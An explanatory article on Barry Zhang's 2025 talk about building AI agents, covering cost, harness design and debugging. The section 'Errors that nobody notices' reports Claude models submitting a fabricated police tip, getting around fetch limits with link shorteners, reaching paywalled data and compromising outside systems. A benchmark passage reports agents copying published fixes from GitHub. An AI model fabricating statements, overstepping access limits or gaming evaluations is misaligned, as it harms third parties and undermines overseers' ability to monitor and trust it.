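# Barry Zhang's Talk "How We Build Effective Agents" (AI Engineer Summit, New York, February 2025)

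## What was the talk, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

*How We Build Effective Agents* is a 15-minute talk that Barry Zhang, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, gave to software builders in New York on 21 February 2025. Zhang uses "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop and decides its next step from the results. He argued that agents suit only some tasks ("don't build agents for everything"), that builders who need one should start with very few parts ("keep it simple"), and that they should improve it by looking at the task from the model's point of view ("think like your agents").

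The talk's ideas came from *Building effective agents*, an essay Zhang wrote with his colleague Erik Schluntz, which Anthropic published on 19 December 2024. Zhang told the audience he would go deeper into three points from the essay and finish with some personal musings.

### The speaker and the summit

In 2023 Zhang was building AI products at Meta, where, he said, staff could change their job description to anything they wanted. He had just read a blog post by Shawn Wang (swyx) about a new kind of job, the "AI engineer", and decided to become Meta's first. He liked the post's emphasis on practicality. According to the conference's profile, AI Engineer's *Barry Zhang*, he and a friend also built a tool for querying their overflowing bookmark collections. They used ChatGPT to learn to code it, and described themselves at the time as non-engineers by trade. By the time of the talk he was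 at Anthropic, the "we" in the title, and his examples were agents that Anthropic had built for itself or for customers.

Wang also curated the event, the AI Engineer Summit. Its organiser, AI Engineer, gave the 2025 edition the theme "Agents at Work", banned vendor pitches and told newcomers to the field to wait for a different conference. The organisers' call for applicants, Latent Space's *Announcing AI Engineer Summit NYC*, promised that everyone in the room would have put agents into production, meaning real use, and warned that they would reject any "agent" that was only a chatbot. The venue, The Times Center, reported 460 guests in *AI Engineer Summit 2025* (2025). Wang (2025) said from the stage that morning, in *Why Agent Engineering*, that about 20,000 more people were watching the livestream.

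The mood was more mixed than the theme suggests. The ticket page quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and the organisers hoped for a "Year of Agents". Yet Latent Space conceded in the announcement that "significant gaps remain between expectation and reality". Wang opened the engineering day by remarking that people who make predictions often confuse what they want with what will happen. In a quiz game the day before, "agents" came second among buzzwords everyone was tired of hearing. In March 2024, Wang and his podcast co-host had been advising companies to take the word off their branding, and they were now advising them to put it back. Zhang began his talk by telling people when not to use agents, which probably suited this audience well.

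The summit schedule and speakers' remarks indicate that Zhang spoke on Friday 21 February 2025. AI Engineer scheduled the engineering sessions for that day and the workshops for Saturday. Zhang recommended a workshop "tomorrow morning" by his colleague Mahesh Murag on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The video description for Murag (2025), *Building Agents with Model Context Protocol*, places that session on the summit's workshop day. On Friday morning, Wang also referred to Zhang's talk as still to come.

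The separate video's release date is less certain, but 4 April 2025 is the better guess. One listing gives that date, while an AI security site's entry for AI Engineer's *How We Build Effective Agents* (2025) gives 24 April. The site also gives 24 April for AI Engineer's *Why Agent Engineering* (2025), which looks more like the day somebody added a batch of videos. The exact date matters little, since Latent Space (2025) was already directing readers to the engineering track on YouTube, live and on demand, during the summit.

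### The working vocabulary

A language model takes in text and writes text in response, and programmers refer to one such exchange as a call. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Companies such as Anthropic charge by the token, so a system costs more to run when its model reads and writes more. It usually also takes longer, and engineers call the wait latency.

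The context window is all the text and images a model can take into account at one step. A model has general knowledge from training, but information about the current task has to be in the window. If a customer's order history is in a database and nobody has copied it into the window, the model can't use it at that step. Zhang's advice to think like an agent is based almost entirely on this limit.

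Part of the context window usually holds a system prompt, the standing instructions that give the agent its goals, limits and expected behaviour. The rest fills with the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far.

Tools are how a model affects anything outside the conversation. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a search, a file edit or a mouse click. The developer first gives the model a definition of each tool, which states what it does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model includes a structured request in its reply. An ordinary program then carries out the request and puts the result into the context window for the next call. Zhang uses "environment" to mean the system that the model reaches through its tools, such as a code repository or a computer desktop.

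### From single calls to agents

Zhang began with a short history of how developers came to build agents. He said most of them started with single model calls to summarise, classify or extract information, which "felt like magic two to three years ago" but had since become routine. One call was often not enough, so they began to combine several in an order fixed in advance, which Anthropic calls a workflow. By early 2025, models had become capable enough for agents to appear in real products, mostly agents built for one field.

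An invented case shows the difference. A customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

With a single call, the shop's software sends the message to a model once and asks for a draft reply. An employee reads the draft, looks up the order and issues or refuses the refund.

In a workflow, a programmer writes the steps in advance, and the program determines which one runs next. One model call sorts the customer's message into general question, refund request or technical support. For a refund request, ordinary code finds the order number, looks up the purchase and checks whether it falls within the shop's time limit. A second model call then writes the reply, and code issues the refund.

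An agent gets the message, a system prompt containing the refund policy, and tools to search the orders, open a delivery record, issue a refund, and pass the case to a human. Suppose the message contains no order number and the customer bought two kettles, one of which the shop has already replaced. The agent might search by email address, find both orders, check the delivery records, write back to ask which kettle is broken, and issue a refund only after the customer answers. Nobody planned that sequence in advance. The workflow would have stopped at the missing order number unless its programmer had written a branch for that case.

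This is the distinction that Schluntz and Zhang drew in the essay. They defined workflows as systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They called both "agentic systems". They had to define these terms because the field had no agreed meaning for "agent". In *Building effective agents*, a blog note from the day after the essay appeared, the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. By Wang's count, Willison had collected some 300 definitions, which Wang sorted by what they stress: goals, tools, control flow, long-running processes, delegated authority or completing a task in several steps. OpenAI added another the day before Zhang spoke. As quoted in Latent Space's *Agent Engineering*, it describes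 a model with instructions and tools inside a runtime, and does not mention who picks the next step. Anthropic's definition depends entirely on who picks the next step, and a reader who brings a looser one to the talk will misread its first piece of advice. Zhang said that he and his colleagues "really like" workflows, and he was not advising people against them.

The kettle example also shows the drawbacks of moving from one kind of system to the next. A bad draft from the single call does almost no harm, because a person reads it before the customer does. The agent makes perhaps six calls instead of one, the customer waits longer, and a mistake can send money to the wrong place. Zhang's general rule was that as builders give these systems more agency, the systems become more useful and capable, but "the cost, the latency, the consequences of errors also go up".

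He presented this as a broad trend and gave no measurements, though the mechanism is fairly clear. Workflows already add some cost and latency, which he described as a trade for better performance. A workflow's author can estimate the cost from the code, but an agent's cost is harder to predict because it may take four steps or forty. Schluntz and Zhang had also warned in the essay that an agent's errors can compound. If the agent in the example picks the wrong order at the start, every later step builds on that mistake.

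Zhang thought it was too early to name what comes after agents. Single agents might become much more general, or several agents might start to share work and delegate to each other.

### The essay behind the talk

Schluntz and Zhang wrote the essay after a year in which Anthropic had worked with dozens of teams building agents. They reported that the most successful teams had used simple patterns that fit together instead of complex frameworks, which are ready-made software packages for building agentic systems. They advised finding the simplest solution that works and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. For many applications, they wrote, a single well-tuned call to a model is enough, provided the model gets relevant documents and a few worked examples. They granted that frameworks make it easy to get started, but worried that the extra layers hide the actual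 prompts and responses, which makes faults hard to find. They also said that wrong assumptions about how the frameworks work underneath were a common source of customer error.

The evidence is experience and nothing more formal. The essay contains no count of how many teams succeeded with which design, and Anthropic's customers are not a random sample of anything. Its lasting contribution was probably the catalogue of five workflow patterns:

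- Prompt chaining splits a task into fixed steps, and each call works on the output of the one before, as when a model writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and a further call writes the document.
- Routing sorts an input and sends it to a specialised prompt or model, which is what happens to the refund request in the kettle workflow.
- Parallelization runs several calls at the same time, either on separate pieces of a task or on the same task repeatedly so that the program can compare or count the answers.
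- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one model breaks a task into pieces, hands them to other models and combines what comes back.
- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call produces a draft and another criticises it, and the two repeat in a loop.

The orchestrator resembles an agent because it chooses the subtasks itself, depending on the input. Schluntz and Zhang still counted it as a workflow, presumably because the programmer has fixed the overall pattern of dividing, delegating and combining. They reserved agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and they advised builders to test agents in a closed-off environment and set stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds.

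Anthropic has edited *Building effective agents* since publishing it. In a copy from April 2025, the example of routing sends easy questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku and hard ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later online version instead names Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not exist when the essay came out. The definitions, the five patterns and the closing principles are the same in both versions.

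Only one of the essay's three closing principles, simplicity, is also among the talk's three. The other two were transparency, meaning that an agent should show its planning steps, and careful design of what Schluntz and Zhang called the agent-computer interface, which covers the tools, their descriptions and the testing of both. They learned the value of careful tool design while building a coding agent. After the model moved to another folder, it kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

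In the talk, Zhang reduced the essay's discussion of transparency to a remark that builders should present an agent's progress in a way that wins users' trust. Tools remained central, but he left the detail to Murag's workshop. He omitted the five patterns and the warning about frameworks. In the essay, Schluntz and Zhang had recommended agents for customer support and coding, their two showcase uses. On stage, Zhang kept coding but used high-volume customer support as his example of a job for a workflow.

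"Don't build agents for everything" came from advice in the body of the essay, which Zhang moved to the front and expanded with a checklist. "Think like your agents" grew out of a tip in an appendix, where Schluntz and Zhang told developers to put themselves "in the model's shoes" when writing tool descriptions. Zhang extended the tip to everything in the context window and turned it into an exercise in which developers attempt a whole task with only what the agent can see. He also added closing musings on how to hold agents to a budget, whether agents could improve their own tools, and how several agents working together should communicate.

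## When does Zhang say an agent is worth building?

Zhang gave a checklist of four tests: how complex the task is, how much it is worth, whether the model can do the critical parts, and what happens when the model gets something wrong. When a task fails a test, his advice is nearly always to build something smaller.

### The checklist

Zhang first considers how complex the task is, because agents "thrive in ambiguous problem spaces". A decision tree maps every choice a task can involve and where each choice leads. If a builder can easily draw the whole tree, Zhang advises programming it as a workflow and then improving each point in the tree separately. This costs less than building an agent and gives the builder more control. The refund for a cracked kettle is a borderline case, because most of its tree fits on one page and only unusual cases, such as a customer with two kettles, fall outside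 it.

The next test is whether the task is valuable enough to justify the cost of an agent, which uses some of its tokens exploring paths that lead nowhere. Zhang gave the example of a high-volume customer support system with a budget of about ten cents per task, which he said buys only 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. His advice in that case was to "use a workflow to solve the most common scenarios" and get most of the value that way.

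The builder should then check the capabilities the task depends on. A coding agent has to write good code, debug it and recover from its own errors. A weakness in one of these is probably not fatal, Zhang said, but it multiplies cost and latency. When his team finds one, it reduces the scope, simplifies the task and tries again.

The last test is how serious an error would be and how hard it would be to discover. An obvious mistake in a draft email takes a minute to fix, but a serious mistake that is hard to notice can repeat for months. Zhang thought builders would struggle to trust an agent with much autonomy when such mistakes are possible. They can give it read-only access or have a person approve its actions, but both limit how far the agent scales. In a shop that uses an agent for refunds, an employee would still have to approve each refund, or issue it if the agent had read-only access,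 so more refunds would require more employees.

Zhang then applied all four tests to coding. Getting from a design document to a pull request (a set of proposed changes that colleagues review) is ambiguous and complex. Good code is valuable. Claude was already good at many parts of the work. And developers can check the output with unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer, and with continuous integration, which runs such tests automatically whenever the code changes. He thought being able to check the output probably explained why so many coding agents were succeeding. Pull requests help too, because a proposed change takes effect only after somebody accepts it.

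### What ten cents buys

The support budget, ten cents for 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, is the only number in the checklist. It works out to between $2.00 and $3.33 per million tokens. In February 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its main model for agents. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 and $4. Zhang didn't name a model, but his lower figure fits Sonnet if nearly all the tokens are input, since ten cents buys about 33,000 input tokens. At full price, 50,000 tokens on Sonnet would cost more than ten cents, so he was probably rounding or assuming a discount.

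Fifty thousand tokens is roughly the length of a short novel, but an agent handling a complaint about a kettle can use them up quickly because the model keeps no memory between calls. At each step the program resends the whole context window, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the results of every earlier step, and the builder pays for all of it again.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the model reads 5,000 tokens on the first call and 1,000 more on each later call, because the latest request and its result are added to the record. Over n calls, it reads 5,000n + 500n(n−1) tokens. That is 26,000 tokens for four calls, 45,000 for six and 56,000 for seven, so Zhang's budget covers four to six calls, not counting what the model writes. If it writes 300 tokens per call, four calls on Sonnet cost 9.6 cents and a fifth exceeds the budget.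 The kettle agent, which needed perhaps six calls, would exceed it before issuing the refund.

If a weak capability causes an agent to make mistakes and take eight calls on a four-call job, it reads 68,000 tokens by the same formula, 2.6 times as many as it would in four calls.

Prompt caching lowers the cost considerably. The provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less when the next call starts with the same text. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for reading from the cache and a quarter more than the normal price for adding new text to it. In the illustration, the first call stores 5,000 tokens, and each later call rereads the old text at the lower price and stores 1,000 new tokens. The input for n calls then costs as much as 6,250 + 1,750(n−1) + 50(n−1)(n−2) tokens at the normal price. Ten cents now pays for eight calls on Sonnet,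 including the model's output, which is enough to complete the customer's refund.

The table shows the same calculation for two models from early 2025 and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2025 and still sold a year later.

| Model, with price per million tokens read / written | Calls for ten cents, no caching | Calls for ten cents, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3 / $15) | 4 | 8 |
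| Claude 3.5 Haiku ($0.80 / $4) | 10 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1 / $5, at launch) | 9 | 22 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from autumn 2025, launched at the same prices as 3.5 Sonnet, so ten cents still buys four calls, or eight with caching. The budget hardly goes further with a model of the same size, but it does with a smaller model that has become good enough to do the job. A builder who moves from 3.5 Sonnet to Haiku 4.5 gets 22 cached calls instead of eight, so a ten-cent budget is no longer an obvious reason to avoid an agent.

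### Is customer support a job for an agent?

Zhang's choice of customer support as a job for a workflow partly conflicts with Anthropic's essay, which called it "a natural fit for more open-ended agents". The essay reasoned that support conversations need outside information and actions, tools can fetch an order history, code can issue a refund, and the company can count resolved cases. But the essay also used support queries to illustrate routing, which is a workflow.

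Budget explains a good part of the difference. Anthropic mentioned companies that charge clients only for successful resolutions, and such a company knows what each resolution earns. If it can spend a dollar on a case, the agent in the illustration can make 20 calls to Sonnet without caching and 55 with it.

High volume favours a workflow even when the budget is generous. It doesn't change the cost of a single case, but the same questions arrive thousands of times, so a programmer can map the common branches and spread the work over many customers. The essay's reasons apply best to the messy cases left over, so a shop could sensibly send common requests through a workflow and pass the rest to an agent. Zhang didn't propose this, but it is compatible with his remark, which covered only "the most common scenarios".

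Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, leans towards the essay's view. It recommends Claude to companies that receive many complex, open-ended queries and don't want to program for every way a customer might phrase a question, though this is partly a sales argument. Support also benefits less from caching than coding does, because Anthropic's cache expires by default after five minutes without use, and a customer may take longer than that to check a product and reply.

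### What teams do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides some of the best evidence on how working teams make these choices. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. Their main results come from the 86 responses that described systems in production or in a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 teams had mapped the decision tree, using structured workflows with the order of tasks set in advance. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has freedom only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a closed-off environment with rigorous automated checks. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened,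 and 47% took fewer than five. Pan and colleagues call all of these systems agents, but under Zhang's definition many would be workflows, or workflows with small agents inside them.

The interviews suggest that the ten-cent example is a special case. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible beside the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agents saved. Latency also mattered less than one might expect, since 66% of systems were allowed minutes or longer to respond. An agent that saves an expert hours of work passes the value test much more easily than one that replaces a form letter.

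The teams dealt with errors much as Zhang had suggested. One agent that helps engineers investigate faults could write bug reports but couldn't change the live system. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their systems, 74% relied on people to check the output. Yet 26% of the surveyed systems served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day, so human checking and large scale may be easier to combine than he implied. When users check the output themselves, the number of checkers grows with the number of users, so his warning applies most strongly to agents whose reviewers are paid staff.

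These results are limited because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied systems that had reached deployment. The results show what deployed systems look like, but not whether simple systems succeed more often than ambitious ones. The step counts date from 2025, and stronger models may have raised them since.

For comparison, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents where "traditional deterministic and rule-based approaches fall short". Its example is payment fraud, where a rules engine checks transactions against a list, while an agent works more like an experienced investigator. A reader's notes, Scrapbox's *A practical guide to building agents (OpenAI)*, list three criteria: complex decision-making, rules that are difficult to maintain, and heavy reliance on unstructured data such as free text.

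Both lists include complex decisions. The maintenance criterion is a good addition, because a decision tree that was easy to draw at first can become hard to maintain within a year. Unstructured data is a weaker reason to build an agent, since a workflow can also include a model call that reads free text. The guide mainly compares agents with conventional software, while Zhang compared them with workflows that already use language models. None of the guide's three criteria covers cost or discovering errors, the parts of Zhang's checklist most likely to stop a project.

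### Can tests be trusted to catch bad code?

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, spoke at the same summit and questioned the property Zhang liked best about coding, that unit tests can check the output. In *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter* (2025), Kapoor separated capability, what a model can do some of the time, from reliability, what it does every time. According to TubeGraph's notes on the talk, he argued that methods that get a model to 90% don't necessarily get it to 99.999%, and that an assistant that orders the right food 80% of the time is a failed product. He objected that the unit tests that might close this gap can themselves be imperfect.

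The theory behind this comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which examines a common method in which a model writes solutions until one passes the tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of its attempts are correct, 5% are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. Then 5 of every 35 passing attempts, or one in seven, are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but they don't improve that ratio. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm done by accepting wrong code, presumably because easy problems pass early and late passes come mostly from hard problems where wrong answers outnumber right ones.

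Better models don't remove the difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often. Adding language models as judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots.

Kapoor is right about unit tests, but the objection weakens the checklist less than it first appears to. Zhang's argument needed code to be easier to check than other kinds of work, and it is. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which compiling a program and running its tests give quick feedback. The team with the insurance agent learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Tests are a good reason to give coding work to an agent, but people still need to review the code. Anthropic had also written in its essay that human review "remains crucial"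 for making sure that code fits the wider system.

### Errors that nobody notices

Outside coding, an error may leave nothing that anyone thinks to check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a tip through the police form there.

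In the text, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, but the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, make purchases, enter personal data or make destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny notes that they did not forbid it to fill in forms in general.

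Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it when the company told them on 7 October, and then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small, mostly because of a spam filter. In the log, a harmful submission looks much like a successful one unless the reader knows what the form is for.

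Discovery can take a lot of work. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July and was still unfinished in October. Anthropic gave no count or rate of incidents, so the report doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

An earlier review concerned more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set of relevant ones, and that the company did not find an incident from January until August.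 Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, a scale of search that few companies deploying agents could manage.

The October report also weakens the case for limiting an agent's scope as a remedy. Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, which means that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Some models used link-shortening services to get past limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Others reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token. Read-only access would have prevented the false tip but might not have prevented those cases, since reading was the problem. In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

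### Setting a budget

Near the end of the talk, Zhang returned to the question of cost, which he couldn't yet answer. He said builders lacked a good sense of control over what an agent would spend, and he asked for "the best way to define and enforce budgets" in time, money and tokens. He expected an answer to open up many more uses.

Enforcing a limit is the easier part. The program that runs the loop can add up steps, tokens, dollars or minutes after each call and stop when the total gets too high. But the choice of unit matters. With caching, the first four calls in the Sonnet illustration cost 5.3 cents but read 26,000 tokens, so a limit of 30,000 tokens would stop the agent with nearly half its money unspent. A time limit is closer to what a waiting customer cares about, but one slow website can use it up.

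A hard stop can also leave a job half done, with the old order cancelled and the replacement not yet sent. To avoid that, the model needs a record of its remaining budget so it can plan around it. Anthropic's products have moved some way in this direction. Three days after the talk, the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets developers set how many tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the space left in their context window. The first feature applies to a single answer and the second tracks only space, so neither sets a dollar budget for a whole task.

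Research has gone further on how to divide a budget than on how to set one. Stroebl and colleagues found that extra attempts soon stop helping, which amounts to a spending rule. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* covers how to allocate computing power when the checks are unreliable, and warns that with weak tests "the planner will optimise the flawed target". An agent that can't tell good work from bad will spend even a well-planned budget on the wrong things, so controlling cost depends partly on how easily its errors can be detected.

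## How does Zhang say an agent should be built and debugged?

Zhang advised builders to start with a loop and three components, get the agent to behave well, and only then add anything else. When the agent makes a baffling mistake, he said, they should look at what was in the model's context at that moment and check whether it was enough information to act on.

### The loop and its three components

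The loop that Zhang described fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
context = system prompt + tool definitions + task

repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply has no tool request:
        return reply
    result = run the tool in the environment
    context = context + reply + result
    if steps > limit:
        stop
```

Zhang's three components of an agent are the environment, the tools and the system prompt. In the broken kettle example, the environment is the shop's order database, delivery records and payment system. Because the use case largely determines the environment, Zhang said the only design decisions for builders are which tools to offer and what to write in the prompt.

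The environment still deserves some attention. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on bugs that programmers had already fixed in public repositories. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

Zhang showed three of Anthropic's agents. They differed widely in appearance, scope and capability, but he said they shared "almost the exact same code". That is plausible, since the loop above contains nothing specific to refunds or programming, and a builder can make a different agent by changing the tools and the prompt.

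He also said his team had "learned the hard way" that adding complexity early makes iteration much slower. He gave no example, but the likely reason is that when an agent has only three components, its builder can change one sentence of the prompt, run it again and have a fair idea of what made the difference. If the system also has a planner, a memory store and a second model checking the first, a fault could come from any of them.

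Some improvements can wait until the agent behaves correctly. For coding and computer use, Zhang suggested caching the trajectory to reduce the cost of rereading it. Search agents make many tool calls, and running these in parallel saves time. For example, three independent four-second searches take four seconds instead of twelve. Nearly every agent should also show its progress in a way that earns users' trust. A customer who sees "checking your delivery record" will probably wait more patiently than one who sees a blank screen.

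### Do simple agents perform as well?

Programmers call everything around the model the harness: the system prompt, the tools and the code that manages the context window. One of the smallest harnesses is mini-SWE-agent, whose first version had about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is bash, the standard command line, and it doesn't manage the context window, so an attempt ends when the window is full. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds special tools for files, a long system prompt and automatic summaries of old material. OpenCode, an open-source product, has similar features.

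Liu and Han ran the same models in all three. Their larger task set came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. The table shows the percentage of about 445 tasks that each combination solved, with two figures where they ran a combination twice.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
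| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code was ahead of mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 percentage points, a difference well within chance. The repeat runs make this study better than most. Changing the harness altered the outcome on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did running the same harness again.

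Some pairings of harness and model did affect scores. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A builder couldn't have learned much about the next model from either result. Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who studied 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With the model fixed, they found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

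*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared three harnesses on 642 tasks and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the model explained 2.7% and the task itself explained 32%.

A simple harness doesn't always use fewer tokens, though. In the same tests, the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, a harness with more tools. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reported a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. That figure is doubtful because it implies that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, even though each turn normally resends the record so far. Vats and Golev suggest that differences in how the harnesses count tokens may partly explain the gap.

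Harness design seems to have mattered more when Zhang spoke than it has with later models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the harness, they ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. These scores come from different teams and aren't a controlled comparison, but a 20-point spread is hard to attribute to chance. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only bash and a text editor to reach 49%, the best result at the time.

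### When extra parts are worth the money

Repairing one fault is a short task with a clear test of success. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at the company, describes a longer task. He asked a single agent, and then a team of three, to build a program for making retro video games. In the team, a planner turned his one-sentence request into a 16-feature specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults.

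The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the team took six hours and cost $200, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a summary of the work. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The team's game was playable, though it had rough edges. That is a large difference, but it comes from one request judged by the person who built the harness, so it proves little about average results.

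Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the system. He first removed too much at once and couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one part at a time. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, he could stop dividing the work into short stages and have the evaluator start checking only after the build. He kept the planner because without it the generator built less ambitious programs.

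He concluded that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

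So Zhang's advice to start simple holds up, but builders should also keep testing whether they still need what they added later. They shouldn't judge every part by its effect on a benchmark, however. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that companies need safety features that benchmarks don't measure. For example, a shop should keep a step that asks an employee to approve a large refund, even if it never raises a score.

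### The dispute over frameworks

Anthropic had warned in its essay that ready-made frameworks can hide what the model receives. The best-known reply about frameworks came from Harrison Chase, who runs the framework company LangChain, but he was responding to OpenAI's guide to building agents, not to Zhang. According to Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*, OpenAI's guide was less well received than Anthropic's.

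Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, accepted much of Anthropic's case. He thought agents fail mostly because the model receives the wrong context, and that a framework that makes the context harder to control "is just getting in your way". He admitted that LangChain's early agent classes had done this. But he argued that a good framework supplies what the loop lacks, such as storage for conversations, pauses for human approval, recovery after a crash and a record of each step for debugging.

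Chase sells these things, but he is right that somebody has to provide them, and Anthropic now sells some of them too. In an early design of Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the loop, the session record and the agent's workspace shared one container, so a crash lost the whole session. Anthropic moved the record outside the container so that a new copy of the loop can continue where the old one stopped. The loop is still simple, but running it reliably for many customers takes a lot of other engineering.

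By February 2026 the two sides mostly agreed. Chase (2026), in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, wrote that frameworks stay useful only if they change as fast as the models, and that a simple model request may not need one. For a first prototype, writing the loop by hand is probably better, because the builder learns exactly what goes into the model's context window.

### Using a computer with your eyes shut

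Zhang's third point was to "think like your agents". He had seen builders, himself included, design agents from their own point of view and then get confused when the agents made mistakes. He recommended doing a full task with only what the agent gets, and he walked the audience through an example for an agent that operates a computer.

When you play the agent, you get one screenshot and a short description that Zhang wrote badly on purpose, telling you roughly that you are a computer-use agent with some tools and a task. You can reason for as long as you like, but only a tool call changes anything. You choose a spot and click. You see nothing while the model computes and the tool runs, which Zhang compared to using the computer with your eyes closed for three to five seconds. Then you get another screenshot and have to work out from it whether the click worked or you shut the computer down,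 before you click again.

A person who tries this soon notices missing information, starting with the screen resolution, which the agent needs because it has to give each click as a position on the screen. If a button is in the middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide, but the model calculates the position for a width of 1,280, it will click at 640 instead of 960 and miss by a sixth of the screen's width. Zhang also wanted the agent to have recommended actions and limits so that it wouldn't explore pointlessly.

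The same way of thinking explains the file-path mistakes that Schluntz and Zhang had fixed in their coding agent. A relative path such as "tests/refund.py" refers to a different file depending on the current folder, which the agent may have changed a dozen steps earlier. The programmer can see the current folder at a glance, but the model has to work it out from the record of earlier steps. Rather than add a warning to the prompt, Schluntz and Zhang made the mistake impossible by changing the tool to require full paths. A full path refers to the same file at every step, so the model no longer had to keep track of the current folder.

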